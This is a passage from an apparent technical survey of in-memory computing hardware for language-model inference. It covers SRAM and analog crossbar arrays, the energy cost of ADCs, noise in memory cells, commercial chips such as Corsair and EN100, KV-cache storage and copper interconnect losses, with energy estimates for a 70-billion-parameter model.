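A digital array has adders built in among its cells. They form a tree that adds the products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, until one total remains, so 256 rows take eight stages. The answer is exact, but the adders, the bitlines and the running totals all use energy. Rojkov and colleagues note that this energy grows with the square of the precision, as it does in an ordinary multiplier. Doubling the weight width doubles the number of adders, and doubling the input width doubles the number of steps.

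In the analog form most often used with SRAM, each cell has a small capacitor. The circuit charges it to the supply voltage if the product is 1 and leaves it uncharged if the product is 0. All the capacitors in a column then connect to a shared line, and the charge spreads evenly among them. If *k* of *n* capacitors were charged, the line settles at *k*/*n* of the supply voltage. In step 1 of the example, one of the two capacitors in the left column is charged, so the line settles at half the supply voltage. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) converts that voltage to the number 1.

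The addition therefore needs no logic gates. Some arrays also take several input bits at once, using a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) to turn each activation into a voltage. Other analog designs let the cells drain the bitline and measure how far its voltage drops. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* that a cell's current depends on the bitline voltage, which changes during the computation, so the voltage drop is not quite proportional to the sum. Capacitors avoid this problem but take up extra area.

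An array that takes one input bit at a time normally uses its ADC once per bit. Yang and colleagues reduce this to a single conversion by adding two equal capacitors to each column. The first takes on the voltage for the current input bit, then shares its charge with the second, which averages the new value with its previous one. In the example, the combined values are 2, 1 and 3, starting from the lowest bit, so the second capacitor holds 1, then 1, then 2. The three averaging steps divide the total by eight, so the final value of 2 represents 2 × 8 = 16. In simulation, the method improved energy efficiency by a factor of 1.5 compared with converting after each bit.

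### The energy of an ADC

ADCs can use up to 60% of the energy in current analog arrays, according to Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025), in *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing*. A common model for the energy of one conversion is

*E*ADC = *k*1 × *N* + *k*2 × 4^*N*

where *N* is the effective number of bits, the resolution that remains after noise and distortion. The first term covers the steps of the conversion. The type of ADC that in-memory arrays commonly use finds one bit per step, by comparing the input with a reference voltage, so each extra bit adds one step.

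The second term comes from thermal noise, the random motion of charge. A capacitor *C* that samples a voltage picks up noise with a typical size of √(*kT*/*C*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. Each extra bit halves the voltage steps the ADC has to tell apart, so the noise has to halve too. Because of the square root, that requires a capacitor four times as large, which takes four times the energy to charge.

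The noise is small in low-resolution designs. Yang and colleagues use 50-femtofarad capacitors and put the noise on each at 20 microvolts. The formula gives about 290 microvolts at room temperature, which is still far below their ADC's step of 4.8 millivolts.

Rojkov and colleagues place the crossover between the two terms at about 10 bits, which makes *k*2 about a hundred-thousandth of *k*1. If *k*1 were 0.1 pJ, for example, an 8-bit conversion would take 0.86 pJ, a 10-bit one 2 pJ and a 12-bit one 17 pJ.

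### Spreading the cost over more rows

One conversion serves every row in its column, so the ADC energy per product is *E*ADC divided by the number of rows. Adding rows spreads each conversion over more products, but it also requires a higher-resolution ADC. The largest possible sum over *n* rows grows in proportion to *n*, while the variation in typical sums grows with √*n*. Quadrupling the rows therefore makes the range four times as wide but the typical variation only twice as large, so the ADC needs one more bit to distinguish typical sums as finely as before.

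The next table starts from 128 rows and 8 bits and uses the constants above.

| Rows summed | ADC bits | Energy per conversion (pJ) | Energy per product (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.0067 |
| 512 | 9 | 1.15 | 0.0022 |
| 2,048 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.0010 |
| 8,192 | 11 | 5.1 | 0.0006 |
| 32,768 | 12 | 17 | 0.0005 |

Each quadrupling of the number of rows cuts the energy per product by more than half, up to about 2,000 rows. Beyond that, the extra bit each quadrupling requires offsets nearly all the savings, and the energy per product levels off near 0.0005 pJ. Designers can reduce it further only by accepting less accurate sums.

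Language models can be sensitive to this loss of accuracy. In *IMC-CLINIC*, Chen, Chen and Verma (2026) simulated four models on arrays with 512 rows and 9-bit ADCs. The arrays held each 8-bit number as two 4-bit slices, so an 8-bit MAC needs four of the products in the table, which together use about 0.009 pJ for conversion. The scores below are averages over seven multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 36%.

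| Model | Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic | Array, no correction | Array, with IMC-CLINIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 38.4% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 39.7% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.7% | 35.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4% | 44.2% | 64.7% |

Without correction, the models did little better than guessing, and most of the error came from the ADC. IMC-CLINIC reduces this error by clipping, which replaces the most extreme weights and activations with smaller ones. The remaining numbers then use more of the 8-bit range, and their sums use more of the ADC's range. Clipping distorts the largest numbers, so the method searches for the setting with the smallest combined error. The best settings usually kept 50% to 70% of the original range. Even then, the models lost 5 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

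### ADCs with fewer bits

Kavishwar and Shanbhag reduce the number of bits the ADC needs by matching its levels to the sums that are likely to occur. When 256 products of random single-bit numbers are added, each product has a one-in-four chance of being 1, so the sum is usually close to 64 and almost always between 36 and 92. A conventional ADC spreads its levels over the whole range from 0 to 256, and the levels may fall between whole numbers. Their method narrows the range and lines the levels up with the most likely whole numbers. In a simulated 28-nanometre array, it needed 3 fewer bits than earlier methods, and its signal-to-error ratio was four times as high.

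Floating-point numbers cause a different problem because each consists of a fraction and a power of two, and a conventional array must first shift all the fractions to a common scale. Small numbers then produce so little charge that the ADC needs extra bits to detect it. Building a full floating-point multiplier into each cell avoids the shift, but in one digital design that Rojkov and colleagues review, doing so made the array 5.5 times less efficient than sharing one power of two across a group of numbers.

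Rojkov and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the fractions at full size and adds capacitors to each cell to scale its contribution. A small digital adder tree tracks the column's scale. Their model predicts that the ADC needs at least 1.5 fewer bits, and over 6 fewer with the uneven data found in language models.

*In-Memory ADC-Based Nonlinear Activation Quantization for Efficient In-Memory Computing* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) spaces the ADC's levels unevenly, with more of them where activations are common. In simulation, three image networks and a small language model needed only 3 or 4 bits and lost 0.3% to 1.2% of their accuracy. The networks had to be retrained at low precision first, which is harder for a model with 70 billion weights.

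Kavishwar and Shanbhag point out that a single bit matters because each added bit quadruples ADC energy when noise dominates. But the noise term dominates only above about 10 bits, and most of these arrays already work below that. In the model above, going from 8 bits to 5 cuts the energy per conversion by about 40%, whereas quadrupling per bit would imply a 64-fold cut. If ADCs use 60% of an array's energy, this saves about a quarter of the array's total.

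### Arrays, chips and systems

Makers quote TOPS/W at three levels, often without saying which. An array figure covers only the memory array with its adders or ADCs. A chip figure adds the buffers, wires between arrays, control logic and circuits for operations the arrays cannot do. A system figure also includes DRAM, the host processor, power conversion and sometimes cooling.

Verma and two colleagues published a capacitor-based array in 28-nanometre technology in 2024. Its reported efficiency is 8,161 TOPS/W, counting operations on single bits. An 8-bit MAC consists of 8 × 8 = 64 single-bit products, so Chen and colleagues divide by 64 and get 127.5 TOPS/W. This is 25 times the 5.13 TOPS/W they give for a digital 8-bit MAC circuit at the same voltage. The digital figure counts a MAC as two operations. If the array figure counts it as one, the array is about 50 times as efficient. If the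 array figure also counts it as two, an 8-bit MAC in the array takes 0.016 pJ.

Dividing energy by the number of bit products can make an array tested at low precision look more efficient than it would be at higher precision. Yang and colleagues' simulated array reaches 1,023 TOPS/W with 1-bit inputs and 2-bit weights, but only 8.4 with 7-bit inputs and 4-bit weights. The number of bit products per multiplication rises 14-fold, while the efficiency falls 122-fold, partly because a 4-bit weight takes up seven cells in this design.

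Energy efficiency falls much more between the array and the complete chip. *CADC* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated both for one 65-nanometre design running an image network. At the same precision, the array reached 725.4 TOPS/W and the complete accelerator 40.8, about 18 times less.

Most of the loss comes from splitting layers across arrays. The reference model's 8,192-wide layers need 16 arrays of 512 rows for each output, and each array produces a partial sum that the chip has to store, move and add to the others. In an accelerator that Dong's team modelled, partial sums took 48% of the energy. The team sets every negative partial sum to zero so that the chip can skip it. This saved 29% of the energy for storing and moving the sums and 48% for adding them, but the network has to be trained with this rule.

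If the 2024 array lost as much efficiency as the one in *CADC* when built into a complete chip, its 127.5 TOPS/W would fall to about 7. An H100 peaks at 2.8 TOPS/W with 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit figure. The complete chip would therefore be about 2.5 times as efficient as the GPU, compared with the array's 25-fold advantage over a digital multiplier, although the GPU benefits from a much newer manufacturing process.

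### Corsair and EN100

d-Matrix sells an accelerator card built on digital in-memory computing, called Corsair. Converge Digest's *d-Matrix ramps Corsair AI inference platform into full production* (2026) reports that it was entering full volume production in June 2026. In *CORSAIR*, a talk by the company's co-founder Bhoja (2025), the array has an efficiency of 38 TOPS/W, with no precision given. The card has a peak of 2,400 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers or 9,600 trillion with 4-bit ones, and a power limit of 600 W. That is 4 or 16 TOPS/W. If the array figure refers to 8-bit numbers, the card is about ten times less efficient than its arrays.

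ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Corsair In-Memory Computing For AI Inference at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) lists the Corsair card's power as 275 W at 800 MHz and 550 W at 1.2 GHz. Power doubles while clock speed rises by half, so each operation takes a third more energy at 1.2 GHz. d-Matrix measured these figures with a worst-case test and expects real workloads to draw 60% to 80% as much power.

Corsair's weights also move more than the term "in-memory" suggests. Each array handles only a 64 × 64 block of 8-bit weights. Corsair keeps the weights in ordinary SRAM beside the arrays, in 6 MB blocks that d-Matrix calls stashes, and apparently moves them into the arrays when needed. The card's 2 GB of SRAM can deliver 150 TB a second, so the arrays stay busy if they use each 8-bit weight in about eight MACs. This fits d-Matrix's stated aim of running efficiently at moderate batch sizes. At 0.4 pJ per bit,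 the lowest measured energy for an SRAM read on an A100, reading at full speed would take 480 W. Corsair's stashes must therefore use much less energy per bit or rarely run at full speed.

In its product brief, d-Matrix claims 3 times the energy efficiency of GPUs. On its website, it claims 20 times the power efficiency, apparently compared with an H100 running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The company describes the figures in both documents as preliminary. It also claims on its website that one rack can generate 30,000 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B at 2 milliseconds per token, which implies about 60 users at once.

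That claim allows a rough energy estimate. The 8-bit weights take up 35 cards, and 60 KV caches of 4,000 tokens each, also in 8 bits, take up 20 more. If each card draws 60% to 80% of 550 W, the rack uses 0.6 to 0.8 J per token, not counting its servers. That is less than one-fortieth of what H100s use when serving one request at a time, but more than the 0.209 J that a busy B200 used on a model almost half the size. Corsair seems to offer very fast responses at roughly the energy of a busy GPU, much like IBM's NorthPole.

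EnCharge AI, a company that Verma works with, is developing a chip based on charge-domain arrays. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the EN100, a module for the small M.2 slots found in laptops, targets 200 TOPS at 8.25 W. That is 24 TOPS/W, about a fifth of the figure for the 2024 array. This is a target, not a measurement, and what it means depends on the precision of the operations. It is still well above the 7 TOPS/W estimated for a complete chip, so EnCharge expects to lose much less efficiency between the array and the module than the design in *CADC* did.

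### When the model does not fit

In-memory computing avoids moving weights only as long as the weights stay in the arrays. If a model doesn't fit in the arrays, the chip has to load some weights from DRAM, use them and overwrite them with the next set. It then fetches the whole model again for each token, as a GPU does.

More efficient arithmetic makes reloading weights a larger share of total energy. Fetching an 8-bit weight from HBM takes 93 pJ. An H100 has to use that weight in about 540 MACs before the arithmetic takes as much energy as the fetch, and an array that needs 0.016 pJ per MAC has to use it in about 6,000.

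Corsair slows down when it has to read weights from DRAM. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the card's 256 GB of LPDDR5 DRAM as storage for when the SRAM runs out. One card could hold the whole reference model in that memory at 8 bits per weight. But the DRAM delivers only 400 GB a second, so reading 70 GB of weights takes 175 milliseconds, while the arrays need 0.06 milliseconds to use them. The card would have to serve 3,000 requests together to keep its arrays busy. The read also takes 2.8 J, at 5 pJ per bit for the DRAM chips alone, compared with 0.004 J for the arithmetic at 38 TOPS/W.

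The alternative is to buy enough cards to hold everything in SRAM, but the KV cache can take more memory than the weights. ServeTheHome reports an example from d-Matrix's 2026 talk in which 64 users, each with a million tokens of context, need about 935 GB of cache in total. That would fill the SRAM of nearly 470 Corsair cards.

EnCharge's chief scientist, Kumar, sums up the company's approach in *The Efficiency Imperative* as "No data movement. No memory wall." But Chen and colleagues, who also work at EnCharge, write that the arrays are too small to hold modern language models, so the chip has to stream the weights in repeatedly. They argue that in-memory computing still saves arithmetic energy, and that the savings matter most in prefill.

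The reference figures support Chen and colleagues on prefill. With a 1,000-token prompt, fetching an 8-bit weight adds 0.09 pJ to each MAC. Including the fetch, a GPU uses 0.27 pJ per MAC, of which about 0.17 pJ is arithmetic, and the array uses 0.11 pJ, about 2.4 times less. Chen and colleagues also expect decode to reuse weights more in future, because servers run larger batches and because speculative decoding has a small model guess several tokens that the large model then checks in one pass over the weights. They cite a study of a simulated accelerator in which arithmetic took most of the energy after data movement had been cut aggressively.

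d-Matrix has chosen to make reloading cheaper with Raptor, its stacked-DRAM chip. At the earlier estimate of 0.75 pJ per bit, the chip has to use a weight in fewer than 400 MACs, instead of 6,000, to match the energy of the array's arithmetic. A server could reach that in prefill, but rarely in decode.

### The ceiling for the reference case

The table shows the largest possible gain in energy efficiency, assuming that the arrays use no energy and the KV cache stays in HBM. This ceiling depends heavily on whether the weights stay in the arrays. If the weights have to be reloaded, the arrays can save only the energy of arithmetic and on-chip data movement. Keeping the weights in place also saves the energy of fetching them.

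| Case | Weights reloaded for every token | Weights stay in the arrays |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated, batch of 1 | 1.01 | 108 |
| Calculated, batch of 32 | 1.14 | 4.9 |
| Measured, eight GPUs, batch of 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Measured, four GPUs, batch of 32 | 1.05 | 1.2 |

As in the earlier ceiling table, only the measured rows include static power. Keeping the weights in the arrays saves little in the four-GPU test because, with its long prompts, most of the data read for each token came from the KV cache.

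At the Corsair card's peak efficiency of 4 TOPS/W, the arithmetic for one token in the reference model takes about 0.035 J. Including this energy lowers the calculated gains without reloading from 108 to 84 and from 4.9 to 3.8.

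## Storing weights as conductances in analog arrays

SRAM arrays can hold only a small part of a large model, and they lose their contents when the power goes off. Some other memory cells store a number as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through the cell, and keep it for years without power. One such cell can hold several bits, and a grid of them can multiply and add using currents and voltages.

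### The crossbar

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Inputs enter the rows as voltages, and outputs leave the columns as currents. By Ohm's law, a cell with conductance *G* under a voltage *V* passes a current of *G* × *V*, so each cell does one multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents entering a column add up. Sadoun, Zaman Farsa and colleagues (2026), in *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors*, write the current in column *j* as

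*I*j = Σ *G*ij × *V*i

where the sum runs over the rows *i*.

The two-input layer, with weights 2 and 1 for its first output and 3 and 4 for its second, fits in a 2 × 2 crossbar. If a conductance of 10 microsiemens (µS) represents a weight of 1 and a voltage of 10 millivolts (mV) represents an input of 1, the inputs 5 and 6 become 50 and 60 mV.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, 50 mV | 20 µS × 50 mV = 1.0 µA | 30 µS × 50 mV = 1.5 µA |
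| Row 2, 60 mV | 10 µS × 60 mV = 0.6 µA | 40 µS × 60 mV = 2.4 µA |
| Total current | 1.6 µA | 3.9 µA |

One unit of output is 0.1 µA, so the currents represent 16 and 39. The array does all the multiplications and additions at once, and an ADC on each column converts its current into a digital number.

A conductance cannot be negative, so most arrays store each weight in two cells in neighbouring columns and subtract one column's current from the other's. If the first output's second weight were −1 instead of 1, the output would be 2 × 5 − 1 × 6 = 4. The positive column would hold 20 and 0 µS and carry 1.0 µA, while the negative column would hold 0 and 10 µS and carry 0.6 µA. The difference of 0.4 µA represents 4. Real cells always conduct a little, so if the lowest possible conductance is 1 µS, the chip can store 21 and 1 µS in the positive column and 1 and 11 µS in the negative one. The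 extra 1 µS in each cell cancels in the subtraction.

Inputs can be negative too. To handle this, the flash array from IBM and Micron in *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses four cells per weight, where two rows cross two columns. A positive input drives one row and a negative input drives the other. Many image networks pass only positive activations between layers, so they need only two cells per weight.

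Reading a cell for a time *t* uses *V*² × *G* × *t* of energy. At 50 mV, a 20 µS cell uses 0.005 pJ in 100 nanoseconds, compared with about 0.17 pJ for an 8-bit MAC on an H100. At 500 mV it would use 0.5 pJ, so the voltage or the conductance has to be low for the cells to save energy. But smaller currents are harder to measure, and the ADCs often use more energy than the cells.

### Cells that hold a weight without power

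Three kinds of cell are common in these arrays. A resistive cell, or memristor, is a layer of oxide 10 to 30 nanometres thick between two metal electrodes. A voltage pulse forms a thin conducting filament through the oxide, and a pulse of the opposite sign breaks it. A phase-change cell contains an alloy that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass. A short, strong pulse melts part of the alloy, which cools into glass, and a longer, gentler pulse turns it back into crystal. A flash cell is a transistor that holds trapped charge. *Two‐Dimensional Flash Memory* explains that the charge shifts the voltage at which the transistor turns on, which sets how much current it passes during a read.

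All three keep their state with the power off. Sadoun and colleagues say well-made resistive cells hold stored values for more than ten years, though heat shortens that time.

In the reference case, the weights would therefore stay where the operator first wrote them. This would eliminate 13.1 J of HBM reads per token for a single request and 0.41 J at a batch size of 32. It would also remove one of the main reasons for batching, because an array uses the same energy per token for one user as for 32. The remaining energy would be that of the arrays and, with 4,000 tokens of context, 0.12 J for reading the KV cache.

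Such cells would also help a server with little traffic. A GPU loses its weights when it switches off, and two H100s need about a second to reload 140 GB over their links to the server. An analog chip could switch off its ADCs and drivers between requests and keep its weights.

### Errors and remedies

The first error comes from writing the cell. According to Sadoun and colleagues, resistance typically varies by 5% to 30% between devices and between writes to the same device. If the 40 µS cell in the example ended up at 36 µS, the second output would be 36.6 instead of 39. Random errors partly cancel when a column adds many products, but in a trained network the positive and negative products also cancel, so the error can be large compared with the final sum.

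Chips reduce this error by applying a small pulse, reading the cell and repeating until the value is close enough. With such tuning, a memristor chip in *Analog neural network–based wireless receiver* uses about 255 conductance levels between 2.55 and 650 µS. However, an array may not be able to distinguish all the levels it targets. Narayanan and colleagues write each flash cell to one of 16 levels (4 bits), but their results have errors between those of 3-bit and 4-bit digital weights.

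Stored values also change with time. The glass in a phase-change cell slowly relaxes after it forms, and the cell's conductance falls as a power of the time since writing. With a typical exponent of 0.05, conductance drops by about 11% each time the cell's age grows tenfold. A chip can correct most of this drift by sending a known test input through the array and scaling up all the outputs by the same factor, but this cannot correct for some cells drifting faster than others.

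Read noise changes from one read to the next because defects in the cell capture and release electrons. Averaging four reads halves the noise but takes four times as long and uses about four times the energy.

Wire resistance causes a further error, because current flowing along a wire lowers the voltage at the far end. If there is 1 ohm of wire between neighbouring cells and each cell draws 1 µA, the last cell loses about 8 mV on a 128-cell wire and about 130 mV on a 512-cell wire, which could be most of the read voltage. The loss grows with the square of the length. Small arrays avoid it but spread the energy of each ADC over fewer products. Using cells with low conductance also avoids it, but they need longer reads.

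Engineers also use several cells for each weight. If a weight needs 37 µS and the first cell ends up at 34 µS, a second cell can supply the missing 3 µS. The circuit divides the second cell's current by ten, so that cell's target is 30 µS, and a 10% error in it changes the total by only 0.3 µS. This method doubles the number of cells and usually needs extra conversions.

A second remedy is to train the network to tolerate the hardware's errors by adding similar random errors to the weights in software during training. Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model this way would take a lot of computation, so *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) proposes adapting an existing language model without retraining all of it.

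Calibration requires even less computation because it leaves the trained weights almost unchanged. IMC-CLINIC, the clipping method from Chen and colleagues, needs only a small set of sample inputs and improved accuracy by 6.5 to 11.5 percentage points over an ordinary search. But it models only rounding, clipping and ADC errors, and the errors of resistive or phase-change cells would add to these.

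### Experiments on whole chips

NeuRRAM, a 2022 chip with 48 cores and about 3 million resistive cells, showed that one analog chip could run several kinds of neural network. It correctly classified 99.0% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test and 85.7% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which made it about as accurate as software with 4-bit weights. It was also about twice as energy-efficient as earlier resistive chips.

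Narayanan and colleagues compare their flash array with two phase-change chips that IBM reported in 2023. One chip transcribed speech, and the other, which has 64 cores, classified CIFAR-10 images. The next table adds the two main results of 2026.

| Chip | Cells | Task | Accuracy | TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM speech chip (2023) | Phase-change | Speech transcription | 0.9% below software | 20 |
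| IBM 64-core chip (2023) | Phase-change | CIFAR-10 | 0.86% below software | 9.76 |
| SK hynix and TetraMem (2026) | Resistive | Image network MobileNetV1Small | 80.36%, similar to 4-bit software | 21.3 |
| IBM and Micron (2026) | Flash | CIFAR-10 | 95.96%, against 96.39% in software | 4.2 |
| IBM and Micron (2026) | Flash | CIFAR-100 | 76.57%, against 79.8% in software | 4.2 |

IBM's figures count a MAC as two operations, so 20 TOPS/W is 0.1 pJ per MAC and 4.2 TOPS/W is 0.48 pJ per MAC. These figures cover only the arrays and their ADCs and drivers, while the H100's 8-bit peak of 2.8 TOPS/W is for the whole GPU.

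In the flash experiment, the chip did the matrix multiplications and software did everything else. The network lost little accuracy when sorting photographs into ten categories, but more than 3 percentage points with a hundred categories. Accuracy may fall further in language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens at each step.

Part of the flash array's error came from its ADCs, each of which counts how many times the column's current fills a small capacitor. When an input arrives in several pulses, the chip normally discards any charge left in a partly filled capacitor at the end of each pulse, which loses a fraction of a count. Keeping that charge for the next pulse noticeably reduced the error.

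The SK hynix chip is a joint project with the start-up TetraMem and the University of Southern California. 快科技's *65nm做AI芯片能效远超A100！SK海力士这次玩大了* (2026) reports 21.3 TOPS/W at 100 MHz and 11.9 TOPS/W at 400 MHz. The memristors alone had a programming precision of only about 2 bits, and a second array that compensates for errors in the first raised this to about 4 bits.

The project's paper describes the chip as ten times more efficient than an NVIDIA A100 running 8-bit numbers. But the test network used only six of the chip's ten processing units, and the paper gives no measured speed for the full chip. The chip's peak of 2.54 trillion operations a second is theoretical, as Shilov (2026) notes in *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*. The paper also compares weights of about 4 bits with 8-bit weights, and a small chip without external memory with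 a GPU that has 400 W of hardware around it.

TetraMem's own products are at an earlier stage. TetraMem says its MLX200, made in a 22-nanometre process, has passed initial tests, and the company planned to ship evaluation kits in the second half of 2026. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reports that the company has finished designing its next chip, the MLX300, and sent it for manufacture. The targets for the MLX300 are a capacity of up to 64 million 4-bit weights and an efficiency of 50 to 80 TOPS/W, more than twice the best efficiency that the SK hynix chip achieved.

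### Room for 70 billion weights

Storage is the first obstacle to running a language model. The next table shows how many chips it would take to hold the reference model's weights. Its last row assumes a chip with the density of the IBM and Micron prototype and an area of 800 mm², close to the largest that ordinary manufacturing allows.

| Chip | Weights per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 64-core chip | 4.2 million | 16,700 |
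| IBM speech chip | 8.9 million | 7,900 |
| MLX300 (planned) | 64 million | 1,100 |
| Flash at the prototype's density | 4 billion | 18 |

Flash holds many more weights per unit area because manufacturers already stack its cells in many layers. Narayanan and colleagues bonded a logic chip to a flash chip and tested the first 48 layers, reaching about 5 million weights per square millimetre of logic. The logic takes up about 5 mm² and the cells 0.25 mm², so smaller ADCs and drivers would raise the density further.

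An array can use only one of its layers at a time because all the layers share ADCs. A multiplication takes 360 nanoseconds, so going through 48 layers takes about 17 microseconds. If each of the reference model's 80 network layers had its own set of arrays, a token would pass through all of them in about 1.4 milliseconds, not counting attention and communication. Two H100s take 21 milliseconds just to read the weights.

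At 4.2 TOPS/W, the arrays would use 0.033 J per token, and the KV cache would add 0.12 J, for a total of about 0.15 J. The calculated figure for GPUs is 13.28 J per token when serving one request and 0.60 J at a batch size of 32. Nearly all of the saving comes from leaving the weights in place rather than from analog multiplication, because an H100 uses only 0.07 J per token for 16-bit arithmetic, about twice what the arrays would use.

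A real system would save less, since the GPU figures leave out static power and much of the on-chip traffic, and the analog figures leave out all communication between chips. Accuracy is also unproven at this size. The prototype's errors are equivalent to storing weights at 3 to 4 bits of precision, and its test network had 11 million weights, while the reference model has over 6,000 times as many.

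Resistive cells are less mature. Jon Peddie Research's *Weebit Nano opens ReRAM silicon to researchers exploring in-memory AI* (2026) describes a research kit with a crossbar of only 32 × 32 cells, each with its own transistor to block stray currents. Weebit's Eran Briman says most early interest is in small models for sensors and industrial equipment. Data centres need larger models and a more advanced manufacturing process than the 22-nanometre one Weebit's memory has reached.

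### Matrices that change with every token

Attention also multiplies matrices, but its key and value matrices grow with each new token. In the reference model, each token adds 163,840 numbers to the KV cache, so the arrays would have to store 164 million numbers for a 1,000-token prompt before the answer begins.

The first difficulty is write speed. The fastest oxide cells switch in under 10 nanoseconds, but setting an accurate analog value takes repeated pulses and checks. If this takes 10 microseconds per cell and each number needs two cells, writing the prompt's keys and values one cell at a time would take almost an hour. Finishing in half a second would require writing over 6,000 cells in parallel throughout.

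The number of writes a cell survives depends on its type. Sadoun and colleagues put the endurance of ordinary metal-oxide cells at a million to a billion writes, and that of the most advanced cells at over a trillion. Each position in the cache needs one new value per request. If a new request arrives every 10 seconds, that is 8,640 writes a day, and a cell that survives a million writes lasts about four months. If each value takes ten full pulses, the cell lasts only 12 days. Even at ten pulses per value, a cell that survives a billion writes would last for decades.

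Flash is the worst candidate for storing a cache that changes many times a second. Narayanan and colleagues program their flash array by erasing a whole block and then writing its cells one by one, which suits weights that are loaded only once.

The energy used to write numbers into an array may matter less than it seems. A GPU reads every cached number from HBM for each new token, using 187 pJ per 16-bit number. Even if each write took 1,000 pJ, the array would save that much energy after six tokens, as long as its own reads used little.

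This helps explain why researchers disagree about whether the cache belongs in such arrays. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) argues that resistive and phase-change cells can now be rewritten repeatedly using a reasonable amount of energy, and treats noise as the main problem. In its experiments, adding hardware noise to the KV cache made several language models less accurate at predicting text. How much a cached entry matters, and for how long, depends on the position of its token, so the paper proposes protecting only some entries.

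### Hybrid designs

The simplest hybrid keeps the weights in analog arrays and leaves attention to a digital processor with its own DRAM. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this division, which would reserve the DRAM for the KV cache. Groq's chips and GPUs can already split a model in a similar way, with the Groq chips' SRAM in place of the analog arrays.

The traffic between the two halves would use little energy. If 8,192 numbers of 16 bits cross in each direction for each of the 80 layers, 2.6 MB moves per token. At 12 pJ per bit, about the energy of an HBM access, this takes 0.25 millijoules. Delay matters more because each token needs 80 round trips, and each trip can take only a few microseconds if the model is to stay fast.

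Analog storage of the weights does nothing to reduce the energy of reading the KV cache, so this design helps least with long contexts.

Another design stores the cache in analog gain cells, which Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*. A gain cell uses two or three transistors to store a charge that controls a current. Like DRAM, it is quick to write and does not wear out, but its charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it. An array of these cells can compare a query with all the stored keys in one step, but ADCs still have to digitize the results, which must then be converted back to voltages before a second array can mix the values.

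Mixture-of-experts models are a third target for analog arrays. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) studies running them on a mix of analog and digital hardware. Most experts are idle for any one token, and cells that hold weights without power would waste little energy on the idle ones. But the arrays need cells for every expert, so Qwen3-235B would need more than three times as many cells as the reference model.

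Evidence for the hybrids comes mostly from simulations and small models. *Scaling Up Analog CIM* (2026) cites a demonstration of ALBERT, a transformer that processes text, on a 14-nanometre analog chip. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it needs far fewer cells than other transformers of the same depth. No analog chip has yet run a model close to the size of the reference case.

### Training

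Cells that are easy to read but hard to write lose their main advantage in training, which changes every weight at every step. A run of a million steps would write each cell a million times, which is at the lower end of the range of writes that cells can survive. With 255 levels, the smallest change a cell can make is about 0.4% of its range, and a training step usually moves a weight by much less than that. In many cells, a pulse that raises the conductance also changes it by a different amount than a pulse that lowers it, so small errors build up in one direction.

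A chip can add up small weight changes in digital memory and rewrite an analog cell only when the total is large enough. This reduces wear and improves precision, but the chip has to store at least one digital number for every weight and read and update it at each training step, which brings back much of the data movement that the array was supposed to avoid.

Small networks can learn on such hardware. *Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics* describes a memristor chip, built on a design called STELLAR, whose accuracy on new MNIST digits rose from 8.4% to 92.3% with on-chip training. The chip used 35 times less energy than a system with a digital accelerator. NeuRRAM scored 99.0% on the same test with weights trained in software, although the two chips ran different networks.

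Large models also have less to gain, because training already reuses each weight so often that fetching it from DRAM adds little to a GPU's energy use.

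## Carrying data between chips by light

Chips that share a model have to exchange activations, whatever kind of memory holds the weights. Most use copper links, which need more energy as they get longer and faster. An optical link uses nearly all its energy at its two ends, where electronics turn the signal into light and back.

### Losses in copper

The rule that energy depends on capacitance and the square of the voltage works for short wires on a chip. On longer wires, a fast signal also weakens as it travels. Engineers measure this loss in decibels (dB), and every 10 dB of loss cuts the signal's power to a tenth. The loss in decibels is proportional to length, so if a metre of cable lets through a tenth of the power, two metres let through a hundredth. The loss is also greater at higher frequencies. A fast signal also picks up echoes of earlier bits and interference from neighbouring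 wires.

NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* reports a signal loss of up to 22 dB between a switch chip and an optical module for a lane carrying 200 gigabits a second (Gb/s). At 22 dB, less than 1% of the power arrives. Circuits at both ends use energy to compensate by reshaping the signal and correcting errors.

Kohli and Teissier (2026), in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, estimate the energy used to send data over copper cable. Merging data from many slow wires into one fast lane takes about 0.25 pJ per bit. PAM4, which encodes two bits at a time as one of four voltage levels, adds another 0.25 pJ at 200 Gb/s. Signal processing adds about 4 pJ for a metre of cable, for a total of about 5 pJ per bit. Copper cables without amplifiers reach only about a metre at 200 Gb/s, and extending them to three metres takes extra circuits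 that add 1.1 pJ.

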